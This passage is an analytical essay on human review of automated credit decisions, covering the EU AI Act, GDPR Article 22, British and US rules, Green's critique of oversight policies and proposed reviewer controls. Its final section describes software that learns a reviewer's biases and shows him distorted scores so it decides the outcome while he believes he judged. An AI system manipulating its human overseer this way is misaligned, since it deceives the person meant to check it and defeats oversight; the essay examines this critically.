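The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" a result. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

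None of this applies to credit scoring yet. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a group of uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review notes that this group includes credit assessment. A system already in use on the new start date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no final deadline. A lender could therefore avoid the new duties for years by keeping an old model, even after it begins to predict badly and needs rebuilding.

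Article 22 may also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a wider package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states left the change out. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing article still applies.

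### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the British data protection regulator sees this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the safeguards: people must be able to make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision.

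The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated assessment of a person) produced the decision. An employee who approves whatever the screen recommends would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so the Act may often lead to the same result as the SCHUFA ruling, which does not bind British courts. The Act doesn't specify how long a meaningful review takes or what the reviewer must look at.

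In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses a consumer credit to give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, if a lender combines scores with judgement and an applicant fails the score, the reasons must come from the factors that were scored. If she passes and an employee then refuses her, they must come from what the employee considered. An employee who makes a high-side override therefore needs an honest reason that the lender is willing to send to the applicant.

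A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it counted against the applicant, which would hardly satisfy the European court. Regulation B also doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision. The guidance on models that American bank regulators issued in April 2026 doesn't fill this gap.

### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person who can overrule software will do it well enough to protect somebody. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input. Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what all three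 kinds of policy require, and that letting agencies use software as long as a person oversees it makes bad software easier to adopt.

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 100 people a month. A reviewer corrects 20 of those decisions but wrongly refuses 30 other people, so the number of wrongful refusals rises to 110. Without her, the agency might not have dared to use the software, or the law might have forbidden it. Her involvement also lets the agency say that a human checked every case, and blame her when one goes wrong. Green calls this a regulatory loophole that gives a "false sense of security".

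Much of the evidence on overrides supports him. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule, and the Chinese lender's officers slightly reduced its profits. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which machine recommendations did not help clinicians choose antidepressants more accurately. The clinicians performed significantly worse than the machine alone, whether or not they saw its recommendations.

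Defenders of meaningful review can reply that the bail judges had little more than a written report, whereas the call workers in Allegheny County and the suppliers with the slider had information of their own and used it well. This reply is convincing, but it applies only to review by people who have such information, and few organisations provide that kind of review.

A second reply is that a reviewer may make up for her ordinary errors by catching rare failures. Suppose she causes five extra errors in an ordinary month, or 180 over three years. Once in those three years the software breaks and makes 1,000 errors, and she catches 300 of them. She is then worth having, although a study of any ordinary month would show her doing harm. If she catches only 100, she does more harm than good. An analyst who watches the totals might spot the breakdown sooner and more cheaply, since a sudden run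 of zeros in a database is easier to see across thousands of cases than in one.

The third reply is about justice. Green himself cites Reuben Binns's argument that treating people as individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. It would justify the Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants, for example. The argument matters a great deal in courts and benefit offices and less for a credit card, though the Barclays manager who thought repayments would be too heavy a burden was making the same kind of ethical judgement.

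Green wants an agency to justify the software in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to publish the justification for democratic review and approval before using it. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions or ban the software. Evidence about a particular kind of review is hard to get in advance because it comes mostly from trying it, but a limited trial, like the one that gave half the suppliers a slider, could supply it. Approval also depends on honest information. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt on a proposal that misdescribed it, which would have been harder to get away with if the proposal had been published.

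The AI Act includes a weak version of Green's first stage. Lenders that use high-risk AI to evaluate credit will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. They won't need public approval.

### Seven controls

Green's objection is easier to answer if the reviewer has some of what made a branch manager's judgement worth trusting. The table compares a British manager of the 1960s with a typical reviewer at a lender that scores applicants. Some reviewers have much more time and information than the typical one.

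| Control | Branch manager | Reviewer today | What a rule would have to require | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own information | Met the customer and saw the account | Often sees the same form as the software | Contact with the applicant, or documents the software has not used | Staff time, and more room for favouritism |
| Authority limit | A sum that rose with rank | A quota of overrides, or no power to override | A stated range in which she decides alone, and a referral route beyond it | Some bad loans and slower answers |
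| Time per case | An interview and perhaps a visit | Often minutes | A maximum caseload | More staff, or fewer reviews |
| Written reasons | A recommendation on referred loans, usually nothing on refusals | A code for each override, nothing for agreeing | Reasons for a sample of agreements too | A few minutes a case, and some stock phrases |
| Personal responsibility | Could lose his signature after bad loans | Blame for failed overrides but not for failed scores | Equal treatment of reasonable decisions, whether or not she followed the score | The lender absorbs more losses |
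| Later inspection | Visiting inspectors, who mostly saw approvals | Reports on override rates | Records that last until the results are known, and tests of refusals | Storage, and losses on test loans |
| Training | About 20 years in other jobs at the bank | Sometimes a short course | Regular practice at deciding without the score | Slower decisions, and some worse ones |

The law already covers parts of this. An applicant's right to give their side of the case partly replaces the old branch interview, because it can give the reviewer a fact the score left out. Article 26 will require reviewers to have authority and training. But no rule described here sets a caseload or protects a reviewer whose reasonable override turns out badly.

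Reviewers' time is probably the largest expense. In March the invented bank refused 376 people who scored below its cut-off. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, as the Chinese lender's officers do, the work would take 188 hours, more than a full-time job. At $30 an hour it would cost $5,640, or nearly $10 for each of the 576 loans the bank made. That is about a fifth of the $50 a lender might earn on a good loan. The bank could review only the 128 people it refused between 180 and 199, which would take 64 hours and cost $1,920. But each review would still cost $15, while sorting applicants like Mr Reed was worth about $4.80 each. A rule requiring serious review of every small refusal would therefore have to be justified by fairness, because the reviews would cost more than they brought in.

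The bank could also wait for people to ask. If one in ten did, it would have about 38 cases and 19 hours of work. But waiting has the same weakness as relying on appeals.

The authority to override needs to work equally in both directions. Patterson's managers needed approval for a large loan but not for a refusal, and the Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's permission to disregard a high score, so each arrangement made one answer easier than the other. A lender that worries about wrongful refusals could require a second signature to refuse some applicants who score above the cutoff, as well as to approve applicants who score below it.

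Article 14's provision on automation bias would not have helped the Barclays manager, whose problem was fear of blame, not excessive trust in the computer. A lender can't solve this by judging each reviewer only on defaults among her loans, because a few unlucky loans would hide any skill she had. It could judge her reasons soon after the decision, using only what she knew at the time, and judge the whole team's results later, although this would protect some careless reviewers who write convincing reasons.

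Inspection depends on keeping records long enough. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. That is too short to learn much about a loan. The study of the European bank counted defaults over a year, and the American car lender's results took three years. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires of them, so they may have to keep them longer. They would also need to keep the reviewer's reasons and the data she saw, since the software's log alone can't show whether she read anything.

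### One score, many lenders

A prejudiced or foolish branch manager did harm in one town, and his customers could try another bank. If two banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of good applicants will be refused by both. If the banks buy the same score and follow it strictly, both will refuse the same 10 per cent. The Wiesbaden court noted that a score like SCHUFA's normally determines whether a business will deal with someone at all.

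One reviewer can't do much about this. Suppose a lender's software misreads the income of people with two jobs and wrongly refuses 1,000 of 100,000 applicants in a year. If 12 reviewers share a random tenth of the applications, they will see about 100 of these refusals, or roughly eight each. Every reviewer could correct all eight without realising that they had a common cause. The old branch manager mostly had to be right about the person in front of him, but a modern reviewer also has to report what she finds to somebody who can change the rule, and that person has to look for patterns among the reports.

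### Losing the junior jobs

British managers learned to lend through years of junior work. Software now does much of that work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Green cites, described the same problem in industrial plants, where automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them to deal with the failures, which need the most skill.

The first people to review a lender's automated decisions may therefore be the best reviewers it will have. The call workers in the Allegheny study had learned the job before there was a score, so the study can't show how well their successors would catch errors.

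A lender could help its reviewers keep some of their skill by having them decide a share of cases before they see the score. A reviewer who did this for one case in 20 would get regular practice, and the lender could compare her judgement with the software's. The lender would also have to knowingly accept some worse decisions, or pay for a second decision made with the score. The law does little to encourage this. Since July 2026, the AI Act's general duty on AI literacy has required organisations only to support their staff's learning. It expressly does not require them to guarantee "any specific level" of literacy.

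### Advice that steers the reviewer

A branch manager could slant a valuation to get a loan approved, but software could slant its advice far more precisely, because it can learn how a reviewer responds from her past decisions.

Xu and Dean work through the mathematics with a loan manager who is too cautious about good borrowers. The software estimates that an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, which is odds of 4 to 1. In their example the manager responds as if the odds were the square root of what he reads:

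√4 = 2, or a chance of 0.67

The software must report odds of 16 to 1, a chance of 0.94, to make him act on the true odds of 4 to 1. He still makes the final decision and may feel that he has used his own judgement, but the software has determined the result. In another example, the manager favours applicants of his own race, and the software offsets this by showing him lower scores for those applicants. That might make his decisions fairer, but the lender would be altering scores by race.

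The model assumes that the software can identify the right decision and that the manager has no information of his own. If his caution comes from something real, such as news that a local factory is about to close, the software will treat it as a bias and cancel it out, which removes the main reason for having him there. A manager who realises this will start to discount the scores, much as London discounted its managers' praise. Xu and Dean show that the software can then convey only a rough range.

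A lender would have trouble reconciling this design with Article 14, which requires that a reviewer be able to interpret the output correctly. But even a lender that doesn't mean to deceive anyone may end up with scores that are more persuasive than accurate if it keeps adjusting its software so that reviewers agree more often.

The reviewer is unlikely to notice if the displayed scores are wrong, since she sees few cases and learns the results late, if at all. An inspector could find out by comparing the scores with repayments. If 1,000 borrowers were each shown as having a 0.94 chance of repaying and only 800 repaid, the display was wrong. To allow this test, the lender has to keep both the score the reviewer saw and the one the model calculated.
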